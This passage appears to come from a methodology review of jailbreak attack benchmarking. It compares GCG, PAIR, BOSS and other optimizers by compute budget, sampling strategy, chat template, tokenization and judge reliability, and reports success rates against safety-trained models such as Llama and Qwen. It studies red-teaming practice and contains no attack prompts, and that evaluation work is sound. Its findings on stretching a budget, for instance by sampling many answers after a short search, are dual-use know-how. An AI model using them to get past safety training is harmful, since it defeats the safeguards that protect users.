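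Forward passes also differ in how much compute they take. Each of PAIR's passes generates a single token, while each GCG candidate sends dozens of tokens through the model. *Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) puts GCG at 256,000 forward and 500 backward passes, and PAIR at up to 60,000 forward passes plus judging, a ratio of about four to one in forward passes. The gap in compute is larger. Based on the per-step figures in the first table, 500 steps of GCG take about 28 times as many FLOPs as 60 steps of PAIR.

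Query counts make more sense for closed models, whose providers can charge for each call, limit the number of calls or detect many similar prompts. But an attacker can also search on a small open model and send only the result to the closed one. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested this approach by optimizing suffixes on a 0.5-billion-parameter model and trying them on an 8-billion-parameter one. The suffixes worked on 15% of requests, a rate that soon stopped rising as the search continued. This attack needs few queries to the target, but counting only those queries leaves out the entire search on the small model.

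Wall time is the hardest measure to compare across papers. BEAST normally stops after one minute, so it searches more on a faster machine. Boreiko and colleagues replaced this limit for their comparison and let BEAST use more FLOPs.

### Estimating the FLOPs

For a model with $N$ parameters, an input of $i$ tokens and an output of $o$ tokens, the usual estimates are

$$F_{\text{forward}} = 2N(i+o), \qquad F_{\text{backward}} = 4N(i+o)$$

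In a forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives the factor of 2. A backward pass in training does this work twice, once to find how the loss depends on each layer's input and once to find how it depends on the layer's weights. Token-level attacks don't change the weights and can skip the second calculation, so a factor of 4 is probably too high for their backward passes.

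The number of FLOPs assumed for the backward pass hardly matters for GCG, which makes hundreds of forward passes for each backward pass. When Ehghaghi and colleagues varied this assumption, total FLOPs changed by about 1% for large models. The assumption matters more for continuous relaxations, whose steps consist mainly of one forward and one backward pass. Counting 2 FLOPs per parameter per token for the backward pass, instead of 4, lets these methods take 50% more steps on the same budget.

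A bigger source of disagreement is how many tokens to count. Every candidate shares the text before the suffix, so efficient code processes that text once and stores the result. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues allow for this, and their figure for GCG works out to about 40 tokens per candidate if the batch is the original 512. Ehghaghi and colleagues count the full request and suffix, which comes to 80 to 120 tokens. Two papers can therefore use the same formula and still differ by a factor of two or three in their compute estimates for the same search.

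### Trading candidates against steps

Suppose that a model has 7 billion parameters and the optimizer must force a target of 10 tokens with a suffix of 15, with no other text in the input. *Claudini* uses these lengths for its tests with random targets and allows 10¹⁷ FLOPs per attack. A forward pass on 25 tokens then costs

$$2 \times 7\times10^9 \times 25 = 3.5\times10^{11} \text{ FLOPs}$$

and a backward pass costs twice that. Getting the gradient takes one of each, or as much as three forward passes. A GCG step with $B$ candidates therefore costs as much as $B+3$ forward passes, and the number of steps that the budget allows is

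$$T = \frac{10^{17}}{3.5\times10^{11}\,(B+3)} \approx \frac{285{,}700}{B+3}$$

| Candidates per step | Steps | Candidates tested in total | Share of budget spent on gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | about 4,260 | 273,000 | 4.5% |
| 128 | about 2,180 | 279,000 | 2.3% |
| 256 | about 1,100 | 282,000 | 1.2% |
| 512 | about 555 | 284,000 | 0.6% |

The total number of candidates hardly changes, but the search adopts a candidate and computes a new gradient about 555 times with 512 candidates per step and about 2,180 times with 128.

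Once the budget is fixed, the number of candidates per step determines the number of steps. A tester who compares 128 and 512 candidates but runs 500 steps with each gives the larger batch almost four times as much computation. The larger batch will probably win, but this doesn't show that it is a better use of the same budget. A tuning program that can raise both settings freely can improve the score just by pushing both to their limits. The program should instead choose the number of candidates and calculate the number of steps from that and the budget.

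The better batch size can also change during a search. If one shortlisted swap in a hundred lowers the loss, a batch of 128 contains a helpful swap 72% of the time and a batch of 512 almost always does. Four small-batch steps use about as much compute as one large-batch step and produce nearly three improvements on average instead of one, though each is likely to be smaller. If only one swap in a thousand helps, the small batch finds an improvement 12% of the time and the large one 40%. Nearly nine in ten small-batch steps would then fail to improve the suffix and could undo earlier progress. Small batches are therefore more attractive early in the search, when helpful swaps are more common, and the best fixed batch size may depend on the total budget.

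Longer inputs also reduce the number of steps a budget allows, and a real jailbreak includes the request and the chat formatting. With 100 tokens instead of 25, and no stored results, the same budget allows only about 139 steps with 512 candidates per step. Each step also takes more compute on a larger model. *Claudini* allowed 10¹⁷ FLOPs for attacks on a model with 8 billion parameters and 10¹⁸ for one with 70 billion, so the number of steps stayed roughly the same.

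### Success at one budget and across budgets

Most papers report each attack's success rate at only one budget. A success-compute curve plots success rate against computation spent, so readers can compare attacks at any budget it covers.

Ehghaghi and colleagues build such a curve by varying the maximum number of steps, $\lambda$. For each limit they record the share of attacks that have succeeded and the average cost

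$$\bar{C}(\lambda) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\;\sum_{t=1}^{\min(\lambda,\,t_j)} c_t$$

where $n$ is the number of attacks, $c_t$ is the cost of step $t$, and $t_j$ is the step at which attack $j$ first succeeds. An attack adds no further cost once it has succeeded. To summarize a curve in one number, they report the lowest average cost at which half of the attacks succeed.

Curves of attack success against budget can cross, so a result at one budget may not show which model is more robust at another. Ehghaghi and colleagues used PAIR to attack Qwen3-4B and a version of it with extra safety training. The original resisted better at low budgets but worse at higher ones. After ten steps, the attack had succeeded on 98% of requests for the original and 75% for the safety-trained version.

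Their curves for GCG are less informative because they end after ten steps of 128 candidates. That is half a percent of the 256,000 evaluations in the original setting, and ten steps can replace at most half of a 20-token suffix. Where GCG never reached 50% success, the paper lists the required compute as infinite, but this only means that ten steps weren't enough. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, GCG reached 50% after an average of about 400 trillion FLOPs, which is roughly two steps by the paper's formula. After two steps, a suffix still has at least 18 of its original exclamation marks, so much of the success may come from getting several answers to a request rather than from the search.

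Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues argue that reporting only the end of a long run makes GCG look inefficient. Testers usually leave GCG at its default length and compare the full run with a method designed to be quick. In their tests on 100 requests from the HarmBench benchmark, GCG succeeded on 91% against Llama-2-7B after 250 steps, and on 77% against Llama-3.1-8B after 250 steps with 512 candidates. These runs were half the original 500 steps, although the paper's appendix also calls 250 steps the default. Both rates count a request as a success if the suffix from any step works, so they are higher than they would be if only the last suffix were tested.

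An attack that saves its suffix at every step can provide a whole curve of results against budget from one long run, and *AdversariaLLM* evaluates every step by default. This works only if the attack would have behaved the same way with a smaller budget. A method that divides its total budget among several short searches needs a separate run for each point on the curve. Finding the best batch size at each budget also requires separate runs.

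### Matching the budget or the success rate

*Position* requires comparisons to fix either the attack budget or the success rate. The better attack is then the one that succeeds more often with the same budget, or reaches the same success rate with a smaller one. If one attack succeeds on 40% of requests with 10¹⁷ FLOPs and another on 50% with three times as many, the numbers don't show which is better, because the first might reach 60% with the extra computation. When neither is fixed, one attack is still clearly better if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, for example if it has a higher success rate and a smaller budget.

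Li and colleagues' results allow Faster-GCG and GCG to be compared at similar budgets and at similar success rates. With 64 candidates each, the budgets were roughly equal and Faster-GCG scored 7.8 points higher. GCG needed 512 candidates to come close to that score, and it took seven times as long as Faster-GCG did with 64.

That second comparison still depends on how GCG used its larger budget. With the compute needed for 500 steps with 512 candidates, GCG could have run about 3,840 steps with 64. Li and colleagues didn't report such a run. If it scored higher than the run with 512 candidates, switching to Faster-GCG would save a different amount of compute. Equal budgets make a comparison fair only if each method also uses its budget sensibly, which takes some tuning and further computation.

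Attacks given the same budget may also use different amounts of it. In Boreiko and colleagues' experiments, the attacks had different rules for stopping early, so they didn't always use their full budget. Stopping early is reasonable if the attack has succeeded, but an attack that stops because of its default settings might have done better if it had continued. A paper should report both the limit and the average amount used.

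### Dividing a budget between searching and sampling

An attack can also use its budget to ask again with the current suffix instead of searching for a better one. Chat models normally pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time.

Asking again is far cheaper. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues put a GCG step on Llama 3.1 8B at 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs and a sampled answer of 256 tokens at 3.8 × 10¹². The difference comes mostly from the number of tokens the model has to process. An answer takes 256 tokens, while a step with 512 candidates of about 40 tokens each takes over 20,000. Processing the prompt adds 3.2 × 10¹², but only once for any number of answers, so $n$ answers cost

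$$3.2\times10^{12} + n \times 3.8\times10^{12} \text{ FLOPs}$$

Sampling 200 answers takes less compute than three GCG steps. An attacker with a budget of 500 steps could therefore stop at step 497 and sample 200 answers instead of one. Standard GCG uses less than 0.01% of its budget to sample its single answer.

The same study shows how searching and sampling combine. The table gives GCG's success rate after 5 and 250 steps, with either one or 50 sampled answers. With 50 answers, the attack counts as a success if at least one is harmful.

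| Model | 5 steps, 1 answer | 5 steps, 50 answers | 250 steps, 1 answer | 250 steps, 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 11% | 44% | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 46% | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 1% | 7% | 2% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B, deeply aligned | 0% | 4% | 4% | 52% |

The last two models have extra defenses. Circuit breakers disrupt a model's internal processing when it starts producing harmful content, and the deeply aligned model is trained to resume refusing after a compliant opening.

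On Llama 3.1 8B, five GCG steps with 50 sampled answers beat 250 steps with one answer, using about one forty-fifth of the compute. But sampling 50 answers to the plain request, with no suffix, also succeeded 46% of the time, so the five steps seem to have added nothing at that number of answers. A tester who left out the no-suffix test could easily credit GCG with the whole result. The later steps did help, since 250 steps raised the rate to 79%.

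The deeply aligned model needed both many search steps and many answers. Fifty answers achieved little after five steps but a great deal after 250. The best way to divide the budget therefore depends on the model, and a rule chosen on a weak model may leave too few search steps for a strong one.

Across the attacks in the study, sampling between 100 and 200 answers after a much shorter search matched the usual level of harm with the least computation. It reduced FLOPs by up to about a hundredfold. At equal FLOPs, more sampling raised success by up to 37 percentage points. The reduction in computation saves time only if the tester generates answers in batches.

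A comparison of search algorithms should sample the same number of answers for every method. Otherwise, a method that samples 50 answers may beat one that samples only one, even with a worse search. A comparison of complete attacks can instead set one total budget and let each attack divide it differently between search and sampling. *AdversariaLLM* records how much of the budget goes to each, so a tester can make either comparison from the same run.

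### Comparing models of different sizes

Ehghaghi and colleagues use computation to compare models as well as attacks. They borrow the work factor from computer security, a measure of how much effort it takes to break a system. The table gives the average computation needed to reach 50% success and the success rate after ten steps, for three sizes of Qwen2.5. A TFLOP is a trillion FLOPs, and the template attack disguises a request with one of eight standard templates.

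| Model size | GCG: cost of 50% | GCG: success | Templates: cost of 50% | Templates: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 TFLOPs | 99% | 8.2 TFLOPs | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 TFLOPs | 81% | 13.4 TFLOPs | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 TFLOPs | 73% | 22.8 TFLOPs | 94% |

They conclude that scale protects well against GCG, because breaking the largest model takes 20 times as much compute as breaking the smallest. But the largest model is also about 15 times as big, so each forward pass takes about 15 times as much compute. Most of the increase would appear even if both models took the same number of steps to break. The drop in attack success from 99% to 73% is better evidence that the larger model resists a short GCG attack.

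Beyer, Scholten and colleagues divide FLOPs by the number of parameters to adjust for model size when they compare models. This is better for testing whether a model's training made it harder to break. Raw FLOPs are more useful for estimating what an attack would cost, since attackers also have to pay for the extra compute a larger model needs.

The template results are harder to interpret because Ehghaghi and colleagues also count the compute used by an 8-billion-parameter judge. The judge adds the same amount whichever model is attacked, which narrows the relative gap between small and large targets. At the text lengths they give, one judge call should take at least 29 TFLOPs, but the table lists totals as low as 8.2 TFLOPs, so it isn't clear how much of the judge's compute the totals include.

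Researchers also disagree about whether a model is more robust if attacking it takes more compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that forcing attackers to use more compute could protect a model, as lowering their success rate does. Boreiko and colleagues are warier of this approach. They considered a defense in which the target model checks each prompt for unnatural text, which would force an attacker to run the model on every candidate to pass the check. They rejected it partly because the extra compute might hide weaknesses without removing them. A high compute requirement may well deter an attacker with little money, but it can disappear as soon as someone finds a more efficient search.

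### Did the GCG baseline in *Breadth Beats Depth* get equal compute?

Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, propose spending a fixed number of steps on many short searches instead of one long one. Their method, BOSS, runs GCG ten times for 30 steps, picks the four most promising suffixes and continues each for 50 steps. It then chooses one of the 14 resulting suffixes. Each suffix has to work on many requests, so the search uses 20 training requests and the test uses 200. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the success rate was 43.7% with ordinary GCG and 78.7% with BOSS.

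Ordinary GCG and BOSS both take 500 steps (for BOSS, 10 × 30 + 4 × 50). The paper gives one batch size, 128 candidates, for its experiments. If both methods used it and scored every candidate on all 20 training requests, each made about 1.28 million forward passes. BOSS makes only a few hundred more to choose between suffixes.

The baseline nominally got the same compute. But Xiao and colleagues report no FLOPs or forward passes, and their timings of 471 minutes for GCG and 195 for BOSS don't fit equal work. They attribute the saving to the staged search, but rearranging 500 steps that each take the same compute shouldn't more than halve the time. Running short searches in parallel can save time, though a single graphics card limits how much. Slower code for the baseline or an unreported difference in settings could also explain the gap.

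None of these explanations suggests that GCG got less computation than BOSS. If the longer time reflects more computation, GCG had the larger budget and still did worse. The standard deviations over three runs are 1.2 points for GCG and 3.5 for BOSS, so chance is also unlikely to explain the 35-point gap.

Whether the gain comes from breadth is less certain, because BOSS also changes the rule for choosing suffixes, giving extra weight to the requests that are hardest to break. Using the new rule only to pick which suffixes to continue gave 55.0%, and using it only for the final choice gave 65.2%. There is no test that keeps the same short searches but uses the ordinary average loss for both choices, so the effect of searching broadly can't be separated from the effect of the new rule.

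The baseline is also reported at only one step count. No suffix in BOSS goes through more than 80 steps, while GCG's final suffix has gone through 500. If GCG's success on new requests peaks early and then falls as the suffix overfits the 20 training requests, stopping GCG sooner would close part of the gap. A success-compute curve for ordinary GCG would show whether this happens. The gain is also much smaller against Yi-1.5-9B-Chat, where success rose from 70.5% to 81.0%. According to the caption, all the standard deviations in those results are placeholders, so they can't show how reliable the smaller gain is.

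## Implementation and scoring choices that can outweigh the optimizer

Two testers can run GCG with the same settings and the same attack budget and still report very different success rates. Before the search, each tester chooses how to wrap the request in the model's chat format, how precisely to store the model's weights and which suffixes to rule out. After the search, each chooses how to generate the answers and what counts as a success. These choices are separate from the search algorithm, but they can change the success rate more than a better algorithm does.

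### Chat template, system prompt and precision

A chat model takes its input in a fixed layout, called a chat template, in which control tokens mark where the system prompt, the user's message and the model's answer begin and end. Software libraries sometimes supply a different template from the one the model's developer recommends. In *Position*, Beyer and colleagues varied the template and other details while running GCG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, always with 512 candidates, 250 steps and the same 100 HarmBench requests.

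| Chat template | Token filter | Precision | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face library's default | strict | 16-bit | 85% |
| Meta's recommendation | from nanoGCG, a widely used GCG implementation | 16-bit | 78% |
| Meta's recommendation | strict | 16-bit | 77% |
| Meta's recommendation | non-ASCII tokens allowed | 16-bit | 73% |
| Meta's recommendation | strict | 8-bit | 71% |
| no system prompt | strict | 16-bit | 47% |

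The first five setups all include a system prompt, and a careful researcher might choose any of them, yet their rates range from 71% to 85%. Removing the system prompt cut the rate to 47%. In JailTrickBench, by contrast, adding a safety-focused system prompt made AutoDAN much weaker. The wording of the prompt presumably matters, so a paper that says only that it used one doesn't give enough detail for others to repeat the test.

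Storing weights as 8-bit integers instead of 16-bit numbers saves memory but slightly changes the model's outputs. Beyer and colleagues report a 14% loss from 8-bit weights, but they compare 71% with the 85% in the top row, which also used a different template. The drop is six points when compared with the run that differs only in precision. With 100 requests, a six-point drop could easily be chance, unlike the 30-point drop without a system prompt.

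Some templates also insert the current date, so the same code can give the model a different input the next day. *AdversariaLLM* saves every token the model receives at each step so that such changes are visible.

### Whitespace before the answer

Llama 2 begins each answer with a whitespace token, which its tokenizer doesn't add to the target automatically. If the tester forgets to add it, the optimizer has to force the first word of the target at a position where the model assigns whitespace a very high probability. Moving probability away from that token is much harder than moving it between ordinary words. The mistake is hard to spot because the code raises no error and the whitespace often disappears when the software converts tokens back into text.

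Beyer and colleagues measured a 91% success rate for GCG on Llama-2-7B in a run that included the whitespace token. Without that token, GCG succeeded on 63% of the same 100 requests after 250 steps. This 28-point difference is larger than Faster-GCG's 7.8-point lead over GCG in Li and colleagues' test.

*AdversariaLLM* reports that its tokenization corrections raised GCG's success rate on Llama 2 by "up to 28%". This almost certainly means percentage points, though *AdversariaLLM* doesn't specify. The two papers share a lead author, and in the other paper the whitespace token alone raised the rate from 63% to 91%, which is 28 points but a 44% relative increase. *AdversariaLLM* credits several corrections together, but the others probably added little on this model.

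### Token sequences that no text can produce

GCG searches over tokens, but the user of a hosted model can send only text, and some token sequences change when converted to text and back. Suppose a suffix contains the adjacent tokens "foot" and "ball". If the tokenizer has a single token for "football", it will turn the text into that one token, and the model won't receive the pair that the optimizer scored. A suffix that depends on the pair works only for someone who can feed tokens to the model directly.

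Common GCG code converts each suffix to text, tokenizes it again and discards it if the tokens have changed. This check covers only the suffix, so it misses merges between the suffix and the text on either side. *AdversariaLLM* tokenizes the whole conversation instead. Across 3,000 GCG runs and 750,000 suffixes, its filter rejected 56.4% of sequences, compared with 54.7% for the older check. In some cases, up to 15% of the suffixes that passed the older check were unreachable.

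The stricter filter affected 94% of the runs, but a run counts as affected even if the filter removes only a few of its suffixes, which may have had nothing to do with its success. On Llama-3.1-8B, switching from the nanoGCG filter to the strict one lowered the success rate from 78% to 77%, a difference of one request.

Filters should also exclude control tokens, which users of a chat service normally can't enter. Beyer and colleagues found that the reference implementation didn't exclude some control tokens that developers had added to the tokenizer later.

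### Why a faulty baseline is a form of poor tuning

Suppose a new optimizer, with correct whitespace handling, succeeds on 80% of requests against Llama 2, and its paper reports 63% for GCG. The new method seems to lead by 17 points. If the GCG code has the whitespace error and would score 91% without it, the new method is 11 points behind.

An implementation error in GCG has the same effect as a bad batch size but is harder to detect, because the settings listed in the appendix would look reasonable. Extra tuning wouldn't help much, since it would select the settings that best compensate for the error. Researchers also have more reason to investigate a low score for their own method than for the method they hope to beat.

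Running every attack in the same toolbox makes the comparison fairer, but an error in the shared code can still change the ranking. The whitespace error weakens attacks that force a fixed target, such as GCG. It should matter much less for PAIR, which relies mainly on a second language model to rewrite the prompt. PAIR could therefore overtake GCG because of the error.

Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing, token by token, the model's own answers with the target. Testers can do this with a harmless request before running the search.

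### What makes two success rates comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat a measured success rate as an estimate of the probability that a given kind of attack succeeds on a given kind of request. They argue that comparing two measured rates makes sense if two conditions hold.

A fair comparison of jailbreak optimizers requires conceptual coherence, which means that the underlying success probabilities are worth comparing. A medical trial that compared two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under an old one would fail this condition, however many patients it had. A fair comparison also requires measurement validity, meaning that the test prompts and the judge capture what the tester means by a harmful success.

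Test prompts can fail the second condition before any attack begins. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from an earlier benchmark. They found that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. The benchmark counts answers to those last two as successful jailbreaks, even though the model is behaving correctly.

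### Low loss and fixed targets

A low token-forcing loss doesn't guarantee a harmful answer, but a shared target is still reasonably fair for comparing optimizers on one model if they all try to force it. It is less fair for comparing different models, because the same target can be more natural for one than for another.

Nearly all the targets in HarmBench begin with the same stock phrase. Beyer and colleagues gave several models a harmless request for a blog post and measured the loss on an answer that began with this phrase. The loss differed between models and was extremely high for many versions with extra safety training. They suspect that the safety training used similar openings. Such a model may resist GCG because it has learned to avoid the phrase, even if it would comply in other words. The test used only one request, so it is weak evidence of how large the bias is.

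The model R2D2 shows how this can mislead. Its developers trained it against GCG, and it also resists other attacks that try to force the benchmark's target outputs, but PAIR still works on it.

### Judges that disagree

The choice of judge can change which optimizer wins. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three models with 50 AdvBench requests and scored the results with three judges. The table gives the success rates for GCG, then AutoDAN. The last judge is the language model Qwen3-30B, following the instructions of StrongREJECT, a benchmark that grades answers on whether they refuse and how specific and convincing they are.

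| Judge | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 34% / 4% | 90% / 100% | 74% / 86% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 4% / 0% | 36% / 4% | 24% / 16% |
| Qwen3-30B | 18% / 0% | 34% / 64% | 28% / 46% |

On Vicuna, AutoDAN leads by 10 points under the refusal-phrase rule, trails by 32 under the classifier and leads by 30 under Qwen3-30B. Both attacks supplied one final answer per request, so the reversals don't come from choosing among several answers. The study has no human labels for the answers, so it can't show which judge is right.

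The refusal-phrase rule produced the most extreme result in the study. An attack that translates requests into less common languages succeeded in 96% of cases under this rule and 2.7% under Qwen3-30B. When Nguyen and colleagues checked 50 of Vicuna's answers, 31 only translated the request back into English. These answers contained no refusal, so the rule counted them as successes.

Switching judges can change rankings if the difference in strictness varies across attacks or models. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges, HarmBench's classifier and one from StrongREJECT, on more than five million answers from 10 attacks on 25 models. The StrongREJECT judge consistently gave lower success rates, but the gap varied, reaching 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models (presumably percentage points, since these are differences between success rates).

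Chouldechova and colleagues show how uneven errors create false differences. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

$$E[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first model, but 90% and 30% on the second. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem.

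Beyer and colleagues found an example of judge error distorting a comparison in results that Guan and colleagues published in 2024 for OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to an automated judge, o1 responded safely to about 87.5% of 313 harmful requests and Claude to 78.9%, a difference with a p-value of about 0.004. Human reviewers put the rates at 92% and 90%, and the p-value rose to 0.38. The judge underestimated both models' safety, but its error was more than twice as large for Claude.

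*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on outputs from five kinds of attack, including GCG. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were often close to 50% accurate. For GCG outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, one judge had an AUROC of 0.64, meaning it would score a random harmful answer above a random harmless one 64% of the time. For REINFORCE-GCG, which uses feedback from a judge during its search, the AUROC was 0.48, slightly worse than chance.

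These results probably understate how well judges perform in ordinary use. The human reviewers labelled only answers that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful, which left out the many plain refusals that are easy to classify. The study is better evidence that a flagged answer may be harmless than that judges perform at chance on all outputs.

### Answer length and decoding

The maximum answer length can affect the score because the judge sees only the text generated before the limit. HarmBench found that measured attack success falls as answers get longer. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge is making errors, since adding text to a harmful answer shouldn't normally make it harmless. Alternatively, a short limit may cut off an answer after its compliant opening but before it turns into a refusal. Beyer and colleagues recommend judging the complete answer, because that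 is what a user would see.

Decoding turns the model's probabilities into an answer. Many tests use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Beyer and colleagues warn that a model that looks safe under greedy decoding may still produce harmful answers a significant fraction of the time when it samples tokens, as chat models normally do.

Testers often save time by processing prompts of different lengths together, but this can change a model's answers even with greedy decoding. *AdversariaLLM* compared these answers with ones generated one at a time. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two matched for an average of 7.5 tokens with the standard code and about 53 with the toolbox's corrected code. On Phi-3-mini, however, the standard code did slightly better. An early difference could turn a compliant answer into a refusal, though the paper doesn't measure how often such differences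 change a verdict.

The judge can also add randomness if it is a language model that samples its verdicts. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) counted an attack as successful only if the judge returned ten harmful verdicts in a row. The Crescendo attack succeeded 86% of the time with the judge's temperature at 0, where repeated verdicts always agreed, and 32% of the time at temperature 1. Greedy decoding makes a judge's verdicts consistent, but they can still be wrong.

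### Many-trial success and false positives

A many-trial ASR counts a request as broken if any of several attempts succeeds. This is a reasonable measure when attackers can try again, but it isn't comparable with a single-attempt rate. Chouldechova and colleagues found one such comparison in a 2023 paper on Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies how the model samples its answers. On Llama 2 13B, the paper reported success rates of 89% for this attack and 31% for GCG, but Generation Exploitation had 392 answers per request and GCG had one. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%.

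Many-trial rates also depend on how successes are spread across requests. If 20 out of 100 requests always work and the other 80 never do, the success rate is 20% with either one answer per request or 49. If every request instead works one time in five, the rate is about 20% with one answer but nearly 100% with 49. When Chouldechova and colleagues raised the sampling temperature on Llama 2, the single-answer rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the 49-answer rate rose because more requests had a small chance of success.

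False positives accumulate in the same way. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in $K$ answers is $1-0.99^K$.

| Answers judged per request | Measured ASR when the true rate is zero |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 250 | 92% |

In practice, the judge's errors are rarely independent. Neighbouring GCG suffixes differ by one token and may produce nearly identical answers, which the judge tends to score alike. If all the errors fell on the same 1% of requests, the measured rate would stay at 1% however many answers the judge scored. A tester can read a sample of the flagged answers to estimate where a particular attack falls between fully independent errors and errors confined to the same requests.

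The GCG results on Llama-3.1-8B in the first table count a request as a success if the judge accepts any of up to 250 answers. One setup scored only 47%, so the judge's false positives in that run must have been rarer than 1% or heavily concentrated in certain requests. They may still have raised all the rates in the table somewhat.

Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 random variations of a prompt, is much more exposed to errors by a judge that flags harmless answers as harmful. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged answers that humans confirmed as harmful. This correction may be too severe when the judge flags several answers to one request, because the attack succeeds if even one of them is harmful.

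A many-trial attack therefore needs to be compared with simply repeating the plain request. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 unchanged harmful requests 100 times. The refusal-phrase rule counted all 50 as broken and Qwen3-30B counted half, although the success rate for plain requests in the main test was 0% under both judges. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers per request from Llama 2 at a high temperature and reached a success rate of 83%. This is close to the 88% that an earlier study reported for its best jailbreak, though that study used a different judge. But the 160 requests Chouldechova and colleagues used came from the benchmark with the doubtful political prompts, so some of the successes may have been appropriate answers.

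### Sampling error

Even with a perfect judge, a success rate measured on a small set of requests is uncertain. If the requests are independent draws from a larger population, the standard error of a measured rate $\hat{p}$ on $n$ requests is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

For 75 successes on 150 requests this is 4.1 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%. The usual shortcut, adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, works badly near 0% and 100%. For zero successes in 50 it gives an interval of zero width, as if the test had proved that the attack never works. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defenses, uses the Wilson interval instead:

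$$\frac{\hat{p}+\dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$. For zero successes in 50, the interval runs from 0% to 7%.

Comparing two attacks adds their uncertainties. Suppose that one succeeds on 40 of 100 requests and the other on 50 of 100 different requests. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4\times0.6}{100}+\frac{0.5\times0.5}{100}} = 0.07$$

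or 7 points. The 95% interval for the 10-point lead runs from about −4 to +24 points, so the data are compatible with no difference at all. Each attack would need about 190 requests for a measured lead of this size to be significant at the usual 5% level.

The same calculation applies to the first table in this section. The eight-point gap between the two chat templates has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so it could be due to chance. The 30-point drop without a system prompt is more than four times its standard error.

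### Using the same requests and repeating the search

Most papers test competing attacks on the same requests, so the results come in pairs. The comparison can then ignore requests on which both attacks succeed or both fail. If $b$ requests fall only to the first attack and $c$ only to the second, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The table shows two ways in which the attacks could succeed on 40 and 50 of the same 100 requests.

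| | Both succeed | Only first | Only second | Neither | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes are unrelated | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 7.0 points | 0.20 |
| Successes overlap | 35 | 5 | 15 | 45 | 4.4 points | 0.04 |

The p-values come from the exact version of McNemar's test, which treats each request broken by only one attack as a coin flip between the two. A 15 to 5 split would be fairly unusual for a fair coin, but a 30 to 20 split would not. The same requests are usually hard for different attacks, so pairing results by request tends to make a comparison more sensitive. Readers can run the test themselves only if the paper publishes each attack's result on every request, not just the two overall success rates.

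A paired test on one run of each attack doesn't account for the randomness of the search. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) ran the same attack on an undefended model with three random seeds and compared which requests each run broke. The correlation between runs averaged 0.62. When the grader scored identical answers again, the correlation was 0.93, so most of the variation came from the search rather than the grader. At a success rate of 50%, a correlation of 0.62 means that two runs disagree on about 19% of requests.

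Confidence intervals often leave out some sources of variation. *Fair ASR* (2026), for example, resamples its test requests 2,000 times to see how much the results depend on which requests it used. The paper acknowledges that the resulting intervals don't cover how the results might change if someone reran the attacks, sampled new answers or used another judge.

Repeating each search with several seeds, and averaging over all of them, gives a better estimate. But the repeated results aren't independent, because a hard request tends to stay hard. With a correlation of 0.62, five runs on 100 requests produce 500 results but carry only about as much information as

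$$\frac{500}{1+4\times0.62} \approx 144$$

independent requests. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) handles this by resampling both the search runs and the test items, while keeping the items paired across the conditions it compares.

Repeated searches matter even more for a universal suffix, which has to work on many requests, because one lucky search can raise the success rate on all of them at once. Testing that suffix on another thousand requests would measure its strength more precisely, but would give little information about how well the optimizer usually performs.

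## What happens to published rankings when baselines are tuned

Researchers who propose a new token-level optimizer usually run GCG with its published default settings and report how much better the new method does. Xu and colleagues, for instance, ran their baselines with the recommended settings, citing fairness. But settings poorly suited to the test weaken GCG and inflate the new method's lead.

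*Claudini* provides the broadest evidence on how often tuning changes published rankings. It reimplements 33 published methods, compares them on one task with one budget, and then tunes most of them. GCG ranks eighth with default settings, but once tuned it matches or beats all but one of the untuned methods.

### The random-target benchmark

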